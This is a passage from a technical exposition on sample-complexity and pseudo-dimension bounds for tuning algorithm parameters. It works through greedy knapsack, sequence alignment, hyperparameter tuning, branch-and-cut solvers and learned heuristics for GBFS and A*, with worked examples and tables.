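2^N ≤ (ekN)^V · (eN)^P,

and solving for N gives the theorem. For greedy knapsack, V = 1 and P = 0, and the condition becomes 2^N ≤ ekN, the one-parameter inequality again apart from the factor e.

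### Why the bound is nearly the best possible

Balcan and colleagues show that the factors V and ln k are both necessary. For V, they use the voting mechanism with two alternatives and an even number of people, n. In profile *i*, person *i* values the first alternative at 1, person n/2 + i values the second at a small number below 1/2, and all other values are 0. Giving one of these two people weight 1 and the other weight 0 decides which alternative wins, and hence whether the total value is above or below 1/2. The n/2 pairs are disjoint, so the designer can make these choices independently and produce all 2^(n/2) patterns of values above and below 1/2. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least n/2, even though each instance has at most two boundaries and the pieces are constant.

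For ln k, they use sequence alignment, in which an algorithm inserts gaps into two strings of letters so that matching letters line up. Here the algorithm maximises the number of matches minus ρ times the number of inserted gap characters, and the utility is the proportion of a known correct alignment that it recovers. Some letters can be matched only at the price of 2j gap characters, so the algorithm matches them only if ρ ≤ 1/(2j). When every other one of these matches is wrong, the utility goes up and down as ρ changes. The smallest case has two pairs of strings and a threshold of 3/4:

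| ρ | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/6, below | 1, above |
| 1/5 | 5/6, above | 1, above |
| 1/3 | 4/6, below | 1/2, below |
| 1 | 5/6, above | 1/2, below |

The utilities change like the digits of a binary counter, with the first pair's utility crossing its threshold at every step and the second pair's crossing half as often. Longer strings allow more such pairs, and strings of length up to L give a pseudo-dimension of at least order log L. Since P and V are at most 1 here, this growth must come from ln k.

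These examples rule out a substantially better bound in terms of P, V and k alone. A particular family can still have a much smaller pseudo-dimension than the theorem's bound. Fewer instances can also be enough when the dual functions have many pieces but are close to functions with few.

### Regions cut out by hyperplanes

When all boundaries are hyperplanes, a direct count can replace Sauer's lemma. One line cuts the plane into two regions, two lines into at most four, and three into at most seven. In general, the earlier hyperplanes divide a new hyperplane into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So if R(m, n) is the largest number of regions that *m* hyperplanes can make in *n* dimensions, then R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1). The solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for *i* from 0 to *n*, which is at most (em/n)^n when m ≥ n. The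 looser bound 2(em)^n holds for all m, n ≥ 1 and is easier to use in proofs.

With *k* hyperplanes per instance and constant pieces, N instances have m = kN hyperplanes in total. The looser form of the count gives a pseudo-dimension bound of order n · log(nk), and the sharper form gives one of order n · log k. For ten parameters and 1,000 hyperplanes per instance, the largest N that satisfies the inequality is 190 with the looser form and 153 with the sharper one.

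Most of the work in applying the theorem therefore goes into counting boundaries. The table gives results for several families, most from Balcan and colleagues. L is the length of the strings or the genome.

| Family | Parameters | Boundaries per instance | Order of the pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy knapsack, *n* items | 1 | n² | log n |
| RNA folding | 1 | L² | log L |
| Alignment with three standard penalties | 3 | L³ | log L |
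| Alignment with *n* arbitrary features | n | 4^L · L^(4L+2) | nL · log L + n · log n |
| Predicting which parts of a genome fold together | 1 | 2L² · 4^(L²) | L² |
| Voting, *n* people and *m* alternatives | n | m² | n · log m |

The bounds in the two alignment rows differ because the proofs consider different numbers of alignments. For arbitrary features, the proof allows for every possible alignment, and the number of these is exponential in L. With three penalties (for mismatches, gap characters and whole gaps), earlier work showed that only about L^1.5 different alignments can ever be optimal for a given pair of strings. Each pair of these alignments contributes one hyperplane, and the bound falls from roughly proportional to L to logarithmic in L. A similar argument applies to RNA folding, where the objective is a weighted sum of the number of bonded pairs and a score for the stability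 of neighbouring pairs. Among foldings with the same number of bonded pairs, only the most stable can be optimal, which leaves at most L/2 + 1 candidates.

### Counting arithmetic operations instead

Bartlett and colleagues use a different method, which Goldberg and Jerrum introduced in the 1990s. It bounds the pseudo-dimension by how hard the utility is to compute from the parameters, rather than by the shape of the dual function. Suppose that for every instance *x* and threshold *r*, a procedure can decide whether u_ρ(x) > r using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and tests of the form "is this value at least 0?". Every value it computes is then a ratio of polynomials in the parameters. If, for every *x* and *r*, these polynomials have degree at most Δ and at most *c* different expressions appear in the tests over all possible runs, the pseudo-dimension is O(n · log(Δc)).

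The proof again counts patterns. The signs of about *c* polynomials determine the procedure's answer for one instance, so the signs of about *cN* polynomials determine its answers for *N* instances. A theorem Warren proved in 1968 extends the hyperplane count to curved boundaries. It shows that *cN* polynomials of degree Δ in *n* variables have at most (C · cNΔ/n)^n sign patterns, for some constant *C*. Requiring 2^N to be at most this number and solving for *N* gives the bound.

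Goldberg and Jerrum's original bound was of order *nt*, where *t* is the procedure's running time. Bartlett and colleagues' version can be much smaller. For example, finding the smallest of *r* numbers takes about *r* steps, but its tests can involve only the *r*(*r* − 1)/2 differences between them. If the numbers are linear in the parameters, these differences have degree 1, and the bound falls from order *nr* to order *n* log *r*.

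The procedure may also use any fact about the instance, even its optimal solution, without counting the work of finding it, because *x* is fixed before the computation starts. For greedy knapsack, the breakpoints can be built in as constants, and the bound is again of order log n. The procedure doesn't have to resemble the software people run. *Provably data-driven projection method for quadratic programming* (2025), for example, analyses learned projections for optimisation problems with quadratic objectives by writing out a solver's steps as one long procedure of the permitted kind. The method is still widely used, for example in *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026).

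For one parameter, or for hyperplane boundaries with constant pieces, the piecewise theorem and operation counting give the same bound up to a logarithmic factor. Operation counting gives a tighter bound when several parameters interact through polynomials of higher degree. The piecewise theorem can handle a curved boundary by treating each product of powers of the parameters as a separate variable, which makes the boundary a hyperplane in a larger space. Ten parameters have 286 such products of degree 3 or less, counting the constant, so V can be as large as 286. With Warren's theorem the factor stays at 10, because the ten parameters determine all the products.

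For the simplest version of the learned matrix-approximation algorithm, operation counting gives a tighter bound than the piecewise theorem. This version learns a single vector of *n* numbers, and its loss is a fixed low-degree formula in them followed by one comparison with the threshold. Operation counting therefore bounds the pseudo-dimension by order *n*, which matches the lower bound. On input matrices of rank one, the loss is zero unless the vector is orthogonal to every column of the matrix. For these matrices, the piecewise theorem gives a bound of order *n* · log *n* if the orthogonality conditions are written as linear equations, and *n*² · log *n* if they are written as a single quadratic equation.

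The full version of the algorithm needs a matrix decomposition that the permitted operations can't compute exactly. Bartlett and colleagues replace the loss with a computable approximation that is always within ε of it. Their bound then grows linearly with the number of learned entries, whereas the piecewise theorem gives a bound that grows faster than any polynomial.

Operation counting applies less widely than the piecewise theorem because it requires the comparison with the threshold to reduce to a limited number of polynomial tests. The piecewise theorem allows boundaries and pieces of any kind, provided that P and V are small, so it can be used when a researcher knows how often a dual function rises and falls but has no formula for it.

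### Parameters that act through an inner optimisation

A machine-learning hyperparameter α, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights, often affects performance only through training, which finds the best weights *w* for that α. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2025) treats a whole training data set *x* as one instance and defines the utility as the maximum over *w* of some function f(x, α, w). Even if *f* is a polynomial, this maximum need not be one. In the paper's example, f = αw − w³/3 for non-negative α and *w*, so the best *w* is √α and the maximum is (2/3) · α^1.5. Operation counting doesn't apply directly either, because a maximum over infinitely many values of *w* isn't one of the permitted operations.

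They treat a single hyperparameter α and assume that *f* is piecewise polynomial in α and *w* together, with some regularity conditions on the boundaries. They then bound the number of jumps and local maxima of the dual function. A continuous function can cross a threshold at most twice for each local maximum, apart from crossings near the ends of its range, so these bounds limit the number of crossings and therefore the pseudo-dimension. One application is tuning a parameter that blends two activation functions, the non-linear functions applied at each node of a neural network.

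*Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) extends the theory to *p* hyperparameters and drops the regularity conditions. Here the inner problem is to minimise a loss over the weights *w*. The minimum loss is at least τ exactly when the loss is at least τ for every *w*, which is a logical statement about polynomials. Quantifier elimination, a technique from algebra, turns such a statement into an equivalent one without "for every *w*". For example, w² + αw + 1 ≥ 0 holds for every *w* exactly when α² ≤ 4. The new statement involves only polynomials in α, so operation counting applies to it.

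The cost is that elimination can create a very large number of polynomials of high degree. Suppose that, for every instance, *f* has at most M boundaries and T pieces, all of degree at most Δ, and that there are *d* weights. Le and colleagues then obtain a pseudo-dimension of order

pd · log(M + T + d) + p²d · log Δ.

In August 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen improved this in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* to

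p · log T + pd · log(M + d) + pd · log Δ.

They count the connected regions of hyperparameter space in which the truth of the original statement can't change. This removes a factor of *p* from the last term, compared with writing out the final formula and using its full algebraic complexity. Lower bounds of order p · log T and pd · log Δ, the second from Le and colleagues, match two of the three terms. A third, of order pd · log(1 + M/d), nearly matches the remaining term. Each lower bound uses its own specially constructed family, so a particular model may need far fewer instances.

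Both results assume that the hyperparameters and the weights lie in bounded boxes and that training finds an exact global minimum. Gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee an exact global minimum, so the theorems don't cover the weights it returns. The factor *d* also makes the bounds weak for large models. With a million weights, one hyperparameter and polynomials of degree 2, the last term alone is about a million if constants are 1, and each training instance is an entire data set. The bounds are more informative for small models, such as regressions with a few dozen coefficients. Policies computed by neural networks have a similar polynomial structure, but their weights are the parameters being tuned, so there is no inner optimisation.

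These formulas apply when the training loss also serves as the measure of performance. Practitioners usually train on one part of the data and judge the hyperparameters on another, so the analysis must describe two functions at once: the training loss that selects the weights and the validation loss that scores them. For this case, the August 2026 bound is of order

p · log(T · T′) + pd² · log(2 + (M + M′ + T + d) · Δ),

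where T′ and M′ are the numbers of pieces and boundaries of the validation loss and Δ now covers both functions. If several sets of weights minimise the training loss, the theorem assumes that the one with the lowest validation loss is used. The bound grows with the square of the number of weights, and whether that growth is necessary remains an open problem.

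## Branch and bound and branch-and-cut

For a fixed integer program, the size of the search tree is a piecewise constant function of the tuning parameters, so the theory of the previous section applies once the pieces are counted. Counting them is harder than for greedy knapsack, because a different choice near the root leads to different subproblems, and the choices made in those subproblems also depend on the parameters.

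### One weight for choosing variables

In *Learning to Branch*, Balcan and colleagues study mixtures of two rules for scoring the variables a node could split on. Their main example is the score from the opening section, which puts weight μ on the smaller drop in the bound and 1 − μ on the larger. Papers from the 1970s recommended setting μ to 1/2 and 1, and a 1999 study preferred 2/3. The open-source solver SCIP uses 5/6, which performed best in a comparison of five values.

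The weight can matter a great deal even on a small program. One of their constructions has eight variables, each 0 or 1. With one constant set to a convenient value, the task is to maximise

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ + 5x₅ + 1.5x₇ + 1.75x₈

subject to x₁ + … + x₅ = 2.5 and x₆ + x₇ + x₈ = 1.5. No whole numbers satisfy either equation, so the algorithm only has to prove that there is no solution, and ruling out one equation is enough.

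The relaxation sets x₃ and x₇ to one half and all other variables to 0 or 1. Splitting on x₃ lowers the bound by 0.5 on both sides, so its score is 0.5 for every μ. Splitting on x₇ lowers the bound by 0.75 on one side and 0.125 on the other, so its score is 0.75 − 0.625μ. The scores are equal at μ = 0.4. Below this value the algorithm splits on x₇, stays with the short equation and soon finishes, while above it the algorithm splits on x₃ and works through the long equation. If the long equation has 47 variables instead of 5, the tree has a small constant size for μ below 0.4 and about 8 million nodes (2²³) for μ above 0.4.

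The dual function of this instance therefore has two pieces. Other instances can have far more, because the weight affects the choice at every node.

### Counting the intervals

At the root, the score of each of the *n* variables is a straight line in μ. Which line is highest changes at most n − 1 times as μ goes from 0 to 1, so there are at most *n* intervals, each with the same first split throughout. Within each interval, the root's two children are also fixed. Each child has at most *n* lines, so the choices at the two children divide the interval into at most 2n smaller ones. The next level has four nodes and divides each of these into at most 4n.

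With three variables, this gives at most 3 intervals after the root, 3 × 6 = 18 after the second level and 18 × 12 = 216 after the third. In general, n variables give at most 2^(n(n−1)/2) · n^n intervals, and the tree stays the same within each interval.

This argument works only if the scores at a node stay the same when other parts of the tree change. A scoring rule is *path-wise* if the score of a variable at a node depends only on the path from the root to that node. Scores based on the node's own relaxation are path-wise, including the mixture of drops, the product of the two drops, and the rule that picks the variable whose value is closest to one half. Pseudo-cost branching and reliability branching, both widely used, are not path-wise because they estimate the effect of a split from earlier splits on the same variable, which may have happened anywhere in the tree.

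Pruning also complicates the analysis, because the solution that rules out a node may come from a distant branch. Balcan and colleagues therefore first analyse a hypothetical solver that never compares a node's bound with the best solution found so far. It discards a node only if the node's relaxation has no solution or its optimal solution is already integer. The level-by-level count applies to this solver's trees.

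They then show that each path in the real solver's tree also occurs in the imaginary solver's tree. Along that path, the two solvers face the same candidates with the same path-wise scores, so both choose the same variables. If the real solver has built the same partial tree with two weights from the same interval, it selects the same leaf next with both, since the rule for selecting leaves doesn't involve μ. It splits that leaf on the same variable, and the pruning test gives the same result because the partial trees are identical. The trees therefore stay identical throughout.

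The one-parameter argument of the previous section gives a pseudo-dimension of order log(2^(n(n−1)/2) · n^n), which is of order n². For 100 variables, there could be as many as 10^1,690 intervals, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is 5,614, and the pseudo-dimension is at most 5,626. With the constant in the uniform convergence theorem set to 1 and δ = 0.05, about 560,000 training instances are enough to keep the generalisation gap below a tenth of the cap on tree size. The result holds for any performance measure that depends only on the tree.

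### What the weight does in practice

The experiments in *Learning to Branch* used CPLEX with a custom rule for choosing variables. Balcan and colleagues recorded every value of μ at which the tree changed and ran the solver once for each tree on each instance, so they could not miss a good or bad value between test points. They turned off CPLEX's cutting planes, heuristics for finding solutions early and preprocessing at the root.

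| Problem family | Instances | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auctions, "arbitrary" generator | 100 | 200 bids, 100 goods |
| Combinatorial auctions, "regions" generator | 100 | 400 bids, 200 goods |
| Facility location | 500 | 70 facilities, 70 customers |
| Clustering | 500 | 35 points, 5 clusters |
| Separating two classes of points by a line | 500 | 50 points, 10 with wrong labels |

In a combinatorial auction, buyers bid on bundles of goods, and the integer program finds the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. For the "regions" auctions, facility location and clustering, the best weight was close to 1, which ranks variables almost entirely by the smaller of the two drops. On the "arbitrary" auctions, the same weight produced trees three times as large as the best weight did. Both auction families are the same type of problem, so knowing the type isn't enough to choose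 the weight.

These results are for plain branch and bound. A full solver also adds cuts and searches for solutions early, which could make the differences larger or smaller. The theorem doesn't explain why a few hundred instances should be enough. For 500 instances and a constant of 1, counting only the 70 decisions about which facilities to build, the bound on the gap is 2.4 times the cap, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed the cap. But these instances produced far fewer intervals than the worst case, so the true gap is probably much smaller.

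### Tuning every decision at once

A solver also chooses which leaf to open next and which cuts to add. Balcan, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Tree Search Configuration*, bound the pseudo-dimension for all these choices together. At each step in their model, the algorithm scores the available actions with a weighted sum of several scoring rules and takes the action with the highest score. The action and the current state determine the next state. The scores may depend on the whole state, so the model includes pseudo-cost and reliability branching.

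Suppose there are *d* weights in total, at most κ steps, and at most T actions per step. The pseudo-dimension is then

O(dκ · log T + d · log d).

The proof counts the comparisons between actions that could matter. Each step has at most T actions, so there are at most T^(s−1) possible histories before step *s*. Each history fixes the state, so the scores of the available actions are fixed linear functions of the weights. Two actions tie on a hyperplane in weight space, and T actions make at most T(T − 1)/2 pairs. With three actions and four steps, there are at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 histories with three pairs each, which makes at most 120 hyperplanes. In general, κ steps give fewer than T^(κ+1)/2 hyperplanes.

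If two weight settings lie in the same region between these hyperplanes, the algorithm starts from the same state with both, and every comparison at that state has the same result, so it takes the same action and reaches the same second state. By induction, the whole run is the same, so utility is constant on each region. The bound then follows from the main theorem of the previous section, with V = *d*, P = 0 and T^(κ+1)/2 boundaries.

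In branch-and-cut, each round selects a leaf, adds a cut and splits on a variable. If there are at most κ leaves, *r* distinct cuts and *n* variables, a round has at most κ·r·n possible combinations, and log T becomes log κ + log r + log n. The bound therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of actions per round, but in direct proportion to the number of rounds. For one weight, 100 variables and a cap of one million splits, κ · log₂ T is about 6.6 million, whereas counting intervals for path-wise rules gives 5,614. For scores that are linear in the weights, *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) gives a sharper bound.

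### Depth instead of size

The figure of 5,614 depends on the number of variables because the tree can't be deeper than that number when all variables are 0 or 1. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Branch-and-Cut* (Balcan, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to other decisions, provided that the available actions, their scores and the resulting children are all path-wise. If the tree has maximum depth Δ and each node has at most *k* children and T available actions, the range of weights for a single mixture of two rules splits into at most k^(Δ(Δ−1)/2) · T^Δ intervals.

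If the solver makes *d* kinds of choice at each node, such as a cut and a variable, and mixes two rules for each with a separate weight, the regions are boxes in *d* dimensions. The logarithm of their number is of order

dΔ² · log k + dΔ · log T.

The paper states its theorem for a fixed *d*, and the pseudo-dimension is then of order Δ² · log k + Δ · log T. The step-based bound covers families in which the *d* weights can mix any number of rules for one decision, while the depth-based bound covers families in which each decision mixes exactly two.

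The proof also covers a weight for selecting leaves, because it requires only that each leaf's value depend on its path alone. The popular best-bound policy, which always opens the leaf with the highest relaxation value, meets this condition, even though which leaf has the highest value depends on the whole tree. When the weight mixes two such values, each pair of nodes changes order at one value of the weight. A binary tree of depth 100 has at most about 2¹⁰¹ nodes and 2²⁰¹ pairs, so this extra weight raises the logarithm only from 5,614 to about 5,815.

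The square of the depth arises because the proof multiplies the counts from successive levels, and counting paths directly avoids it. With *n* variables that can each be set to 0 or 1, there are at most (2n)^i sequences of *i* splits from the root. For any one sequence, path-wise scores are fixed lines in μ, so the sequence contributes at most n − 1 breakpoints. All sequences together contribute fewer than (2n)^n breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the choice at each reachable node stays the same, so the tree does too. The pseudo-dimension is therefore of order n · log n.

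The same counting argument covers mixtures of *d* path-wise rules for one decision, with hyperplanes in place of breakpoints, and gives a bound of order d · n · log n. For more than two rules, Balcan and colleagues had only a bound exponential in *n* and listed a polynomial bound as an open question.

The table compares the three ways of counting pieces when a single weight mixes two path-wise rules. Each entry is the base-2 logarithm of the largest possible number of pieces, and the pseudo-dimension can exceed this value by at most about 30.

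| Variables | Splits allowed | Counting steps, κ · log₂ T | Counting levels, Δ(Δ−1)/2 + Δ · log₂ T | Counting paths, n · log₂(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,575 (full tree) | 4.5 million | 276 | 106 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6,644 | 5,614 | 764 |
| 100 | 1 million | 6.6 million | 5,614 | 764 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99,658 | 509,466 | 10,966 |

A full binary tree of depth Δ has 2^Δ − 1 splits, so for bushy trees the step count grows exponentially with depth, while the level count grows only with its square. With 20 variables, guaranteeing an error of a tenth of the cap takes about 28,000 instances by the level count and about 450 million by the step count. The level count is worse than the step count when the tree is deep but thin, as in the last row. Of the three bounds, only the step-based one applies to rules that are not path-wise.

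Because the bound depends on T logarithmically, a solver can choose from a very large set of actions. For example, it can split on the sum of several variables instead of one. If the relaxation gives a set of variables a fractional sum, such as 2.5, one child requires the sum to be at most 2 and the other at least 3. There are 2^n sets to choose from, yet the pseudo-dimension is still of order n². For 100 variables and a depth limit of 100, the level count rises from 5,614 to 14,950.

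Allowing splits on more than single variables can make the tree much smaller. Jeroslow showed in 1974 that splitting only on single variables takes a tree exponential in *n* to prove that *n* variables, each 0 or 1, can't add up to n/2 when *n* is odd. Splitting once on the sum of all *n* variables proves it with three nodes, because neither child's linear relaxation has a solution.

### Learning a single cut

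Branch-and-cut adds *cutting planes* to branch and bound. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. A good cut tightens the relaxation, which lets the solver prune more nodes. Too many cuts make every relaxation slower to solve, so solvers limit how many they add.

Chvátal–Gomory cuts come from combining the constraints a program already has. For a program with *m* constraints whose variables are non-negative whole numbers, the solver multiplies each constraint by its own multiplier *u* between 0 and 1, adds up the results, and rounds all coefficients and the right-hand side down. Because the variables are non-negative, rounding down the coefficients can't increase the left side. The left side is then a whole number, so it is still at most the right side after that is rounded down too. The *m* multipliers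 are the parameters to learn.

A small change in the multipliers can decide whether a cut is useful. Jeroslow's problem with 51 variables requires their sum to be 25.5, which can be written with whole-number coefficients as 2 · (sum) ≤ 51 and −2 · (sum) ≤ −51. Only the difference *v* between the two multipliers matters. At *v* = 0.505, the coefficient 1.01 rounds down to 1 and the right-hand side 25.755 rounds down to 25. The resulting cut requires the sum to be at most 25, which contradicts 25.5, so the solver stops at the root. At *v* = 0.52, the right-hand side 26.52 rounds down to 26, so the cut removes nothing and the solver needs at least 2²⁵ nodes, about 34 million. The rounded right-hand side changes from 25 to 26 at *v* = 52/102 ≈ 0.51.

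Balcan and colleagues bound the number of such changes. A coefficient of the cut changes only when the weighted sum behind it crosses a whole number, and each crossing point is a hyperplane in the space of multipliers. Let α be the sum of the absolute values of all constraint coefficients and β the corresponding sum for the right-hand sides. There are of order α + β + n hyperplanes, the cut is the same throughout each region between them, and the tree is therefore the same too. For one cut at the root, the pseudo-dimension is

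O(m · log(m(α + β + n))).

For 50 constraints and 100 variables, with coefficients averaging 50 and right-hand sides averaging 2,500 in absolute value, there are about 750,000 hyperplanes, and the pseudo-dimension is at most about 1,280. Making the coefficients and right-hand sides ten times as large raises this bound only to about 1,460.

Solvers usually add more than one cut. If they add W cuts in sequence, each new cut may combine the original constraints with the earlier cuts, and the bound becomes

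O(mW² · log(mW(α + β + n))).

One factor of W comes from the roughly mW multipliers. The other arises because the coefficients can double with each cut, so the number of integers to cross grows like 2^W, and its logarithm grows in proportion to W. For W waves of *k* simultaneous cuts, kW replaces W in the formula. If no fixed limits α and β hold for every instance, a variant of the guarantee instead uses the expected size of the largest coefficients in the training set.

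These results concern one set of multipliers that the solver applies to every instance. A fixed set makes sense only if each constraint plays the same role in every program, as it might when a company solves the same scheduling model every day with new numbers. Even then, multipliers that produce a strong cut one day may produce a useless one the next.

### Learning to choose among cuts

Solvers normally generate many candidate cuts for the instance at hand and rank them with a scoring rule. SCIP adds up four scores with fixed weights:

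| Score | What it measures | Weight in SCIP |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | distance from the relaxation's optimum to the cut | 3/5 |
| Objective parallelism | how closely the cut's direction matches the objective | 1/10 |
| Directed cutoff distance | the distance to the cut in the direction of the best solution found so far | 1/2 |
| Integral support | the share of the cut's variables that must be whole numbers | 1/10 |

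To tune such weights, Balcan and colleagues compare the candidates in pairs. With *r* candidates and *d* weights, the scores of each pair are equal on one hyperplane, so there are at most r(r − 1)/2 hyperplanes and the pseudo-dimension is O(d · log(rd)). For four weights and 50 candidates, the pseudo-dimension is at most 62 by this argument, compared with about 1,280 for learning 50 multipliers directly. Scoring also allows the chosen cut to differ between instances. If the candidates are all possible Chvátal–Gomory cuts, *r* can be exponential in *m*, and the bound becomes O(dm · log(d(α + β + n))).

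A solver can also add cuts at every node instead of only at the root. If it adds a sequence of *w* cuts at each node, all derived directly from the relaxation's solution, the depth-based argument gives a pseudo-dimension of order n² + nw · log(m + nw). Allowing arbitrary Chvátal–Gomory cuts at every node raises this to order n²w³m · log(α + β + n). Tuning the weights for branching, cuts and leaf selection together gives a bound of order n² + n · log(b₁ + b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the numbers of available splits and cuts per node. The earlier step-based bound for this family was of order 2^n · (log b₁ + log b₂) without a cap on the tree.

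Balcan and colleagues used packing problems with several knapsacks and *cover cuts* to test the effect of the mixing weight. For example, items of size 5, 4 and 3 don't all fit into a knapsack of capacity 10, so a cover cut requires that at most two of them go in. The relaxation might pack the first two items and a third of the last, which the cut rules out. At every node, the solver added the two violated cuts with the highest mixed score, where possible. Each experiment mixed two of the first three scores in the table above and varied the weight in steps of 0.01.

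They averaged tree size over 1,000 random instances from each of four families. Two families had 35 items and 2 or 3 knapsacks, and each item's value equalled its weight. The other two had 100 items and 10 or 15 knapsacks, and the lightest items were the most valuable. No setting of the weight parameter gave small trees for all four families, and a setting that minimised tree size for one could give the largest trees for another. As in the branching experiments, CPLEX ran without its own cuts.

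Many of the curves were fairly smooth, which Balcan and colleagues take as a sign that far fewer instances than the bounds require may be enough in practice. But in the earlier 2021 paper's tests on auctions with 600 bids and 600 goods, average tree size jumped up and down as the weight on directed cutoff distance changed.

### Cuts that change continuously

Gomory mixed-integer cuts also start from a weighted combination of the constraints, but they use the fractional parts that a Chvátal–Gomory cut throws away. First turn each constraint into an equation by adding a variable for the unused amount. Combine the equations with multipliers *u*, and let f_i be the fractional part of the resulting coefficient of variable x_i and f₀ that of the right-hand side. If all variables are whole numbers and f₀ isn't 0, the cut is

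Σ f_i·x_i + (f₀/(1 − f₀)) · Σ (1 − f_i)·x_i ≥ f₀,

where the first sum is over variables with f_i ≤ f₀ and the second over the others.

For the single constraint 3x + 2y ≤ 7, the two families behave as follows near u = 0.6:

| Multiplier | Chvátal–Gomory cut | Gomory mixed-integer cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | x + y ≤ 4 | x ≤ 2 |
| 0.61 | x + y ≤ 4 | x + 0.19y ≤ 2 |
| 0.62 | x + y ≤ 4 | x + 0.29y ≤ 2 |

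The Chvátal–Gomory cut stays the same until *u* reaches 2/3 (and removes nothing here), while the mixed-integer cut changes with every small change in *u*. One instance therefore has infinitely many different mixed-integer cuts, so it isn't enough to count regions where the cut is constant. The two 2021 papers left this family open for that reason.

*Structural Analysis of Branch-and-Cut and the Learnability of Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts* (2022) solves the problem by analysing how branch-and-cut responds to changes in a cut's coefficients. As the coefficients vary continuously, the tree can change only when one of the solver's decisions changes. The optimum of a relaxation lies where certain constraints meet, so its coordinates are ratios of polynomials in the cut's coefficients. The solver's decisions, such as whether a bound is high enough to keep a node, therefore depend on the signs of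 polynomials. There may be very many polynomials, but the pseudo-dimension grows only logarithmically with their number.

For multipliers between −U and U, the resulting number of training instances is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. This result applies to cuts at the root, as *Sample Complexity of Algorithm Selection Using Neural Networks* (2024) notes. The survey *Machine Learning for Cutting Planes in Integer Programming* (2023) calls it positive but "not directly useful in practice". Like the bound for a single Chvátal–Gomory cut, the result assumes one set of multipliers for all instances.

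*Structural Analysis of Branch-and-Cut and the Learnability of Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts* proves that if the cut can depend on the instance in an arbitrary way, no finite number of training instances is enough for uniform convergence. Jeroslow's problem, for example, is infeasible whatever the objective, so varying the objective gives an unlimited number of different instances. For each of them, a rule could pick either the cut that ends the search at the root or one that does nothing. If all such rules are allowed, every combination of small and large trees occurs, and the family of rules shatters arbitrarily large sets of instances. A learnable rule therefore has to restrict how the cut can vary with the instance, as a weighted sum of a few scores does.

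Khalife and Lodi prove the first lower bounds on the number of instances needed to learn to cut. They also point out that the upper bound might be improved when a cut's score is how far it moves the relaxation's bound towards the true optimum. Only cuts that remove the current fractional solution can move the relaxation's bound, and existing proofs don't use this restriction.

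## Greedy best-first search and A* with learned heuristic values

The scoring rules of a branch-and-cut solver have a handful of weights, however large the integer program, but a learned path-finding heuristic can have one value per vertex, so a larger graph means more parameters as well as longer searches. Sakaue and Oki bound the pseudo-dimension for this case. As in branch and bound, they divide parameter space into regions where the search runs identically, count the regions, and compare the count with the 2^N needed to shatter N instances. A* has far more regions than GBFS because it combines the heuristic values with path costs.

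### One number per vertex

In this setting, all instances share the same *n* vertices and the same goal, but each has its own start vertex, edges and edge weights. The weights are nonnegative, and at least one path leads from the start to the goal. For example, a firm might send drivers to the same depot every morning through the same network of junctions, but with different starting points and travel times. An instance that lacks some of the vertices also fits, because adding them without edges doesn't affect the search.

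A configuration ρ gives each vertex *v* a value ρ_v, which estimates the distance from *v* to the goal. The designer may choose the *n* values independently or compute them from other quantities, such as learned distances to a few landmarks. Landmarks can produce only some of the possible configurations, and a subset of a family never has a larger pseudo-dimension than the whole family, so the upper bounds still hold.

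The values can't depend on the instance, so the firm's heuristic is the same every morning. It can't take account of a road that closed overnight, and a second depot would need its own list of values.

Both algorithms keep an open list of vertices they have reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of vertices they have explored. For each vertex they store a pointer to the vertex from which they reached it, and following these pointers back from the goal gives the path. The utility can be any number between 0 and H that depends only on the instance and the complete history of these lists and pointers. Examples are path cost, the number of explored vertices and the memory used. Two configurations that produce the same history on an instance have the same utility on it, so the proofs only need to count histories.

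### GBFS depends only on the ranking

GBFS uses ρ only to pick the open vertex with the lowest value, so two configurations that rank the vertices in the same order produce the same search on every instance. A fixed order of the vertices breaks ties, so a configuration that gives some vertices equal values also behaves like one that ranks them strictly.

GBFS depends only on how the heuristic values rank the *n* vertices, so it has at most n! behaviours. Shattering N instances requires 2^N behaviours, so N ≤ lg(n!) ≤ n · lg n, and the pseudo-dimension is O(n lg n). For eight vertices, 8! = 40,320 is between 2^15 and 2^16, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 15. The goal's heuristic value never matters, because GBFS stops as soon as it reaches the goal. Ranking only the other seven vertices gives 5,040 behaviours and lowers the bound to 12.

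The fixed order for ties makes the proof shorter, but the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose GBFS instead picked the tied vertex that had waited longest. The search would then depend only on the ordering of the values, including ties. There are at most n^n such orderings, and the logarithm of n^n is again n · lg n.

The regions for GBFS are the same for all instances, unlike the breakpoints in greedy knapsack, which differ from one instance to another. The infinitely many configurations therefore amount to only n! algorithms, and the union bound for a finite list applies directly. With 100 vertices, H = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it shows that about 18,400 training instances suffice. The uniform convergence theorem gave about 67,000 for the same case with its unknown constant set to 1, whereas the union bound has no unknown constant.

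### Path costs move the boundaries

A* picks the open vertex with the lowest score g_v + ρ_v, where g_v is the cost of the cheapest path to *v* found so far. In the four-vertex graph of the opening section, the edge from the start to *a* costs 1 and the edge to *b* costs 3. A* explores *a* first if 1 + ρ_a < 3 + ρ_b, so the boundary between the two choices is the line ρ_a − ρ_b = 2. If the edge to *b* costs 2 on another day, the boundary moves to ρ_a − ρ_b = 1. With ρ_a − ρ_b = 1.5, A* explores *a* first on the first day and *b* first on the second, while GBFS explores *b* first on both.

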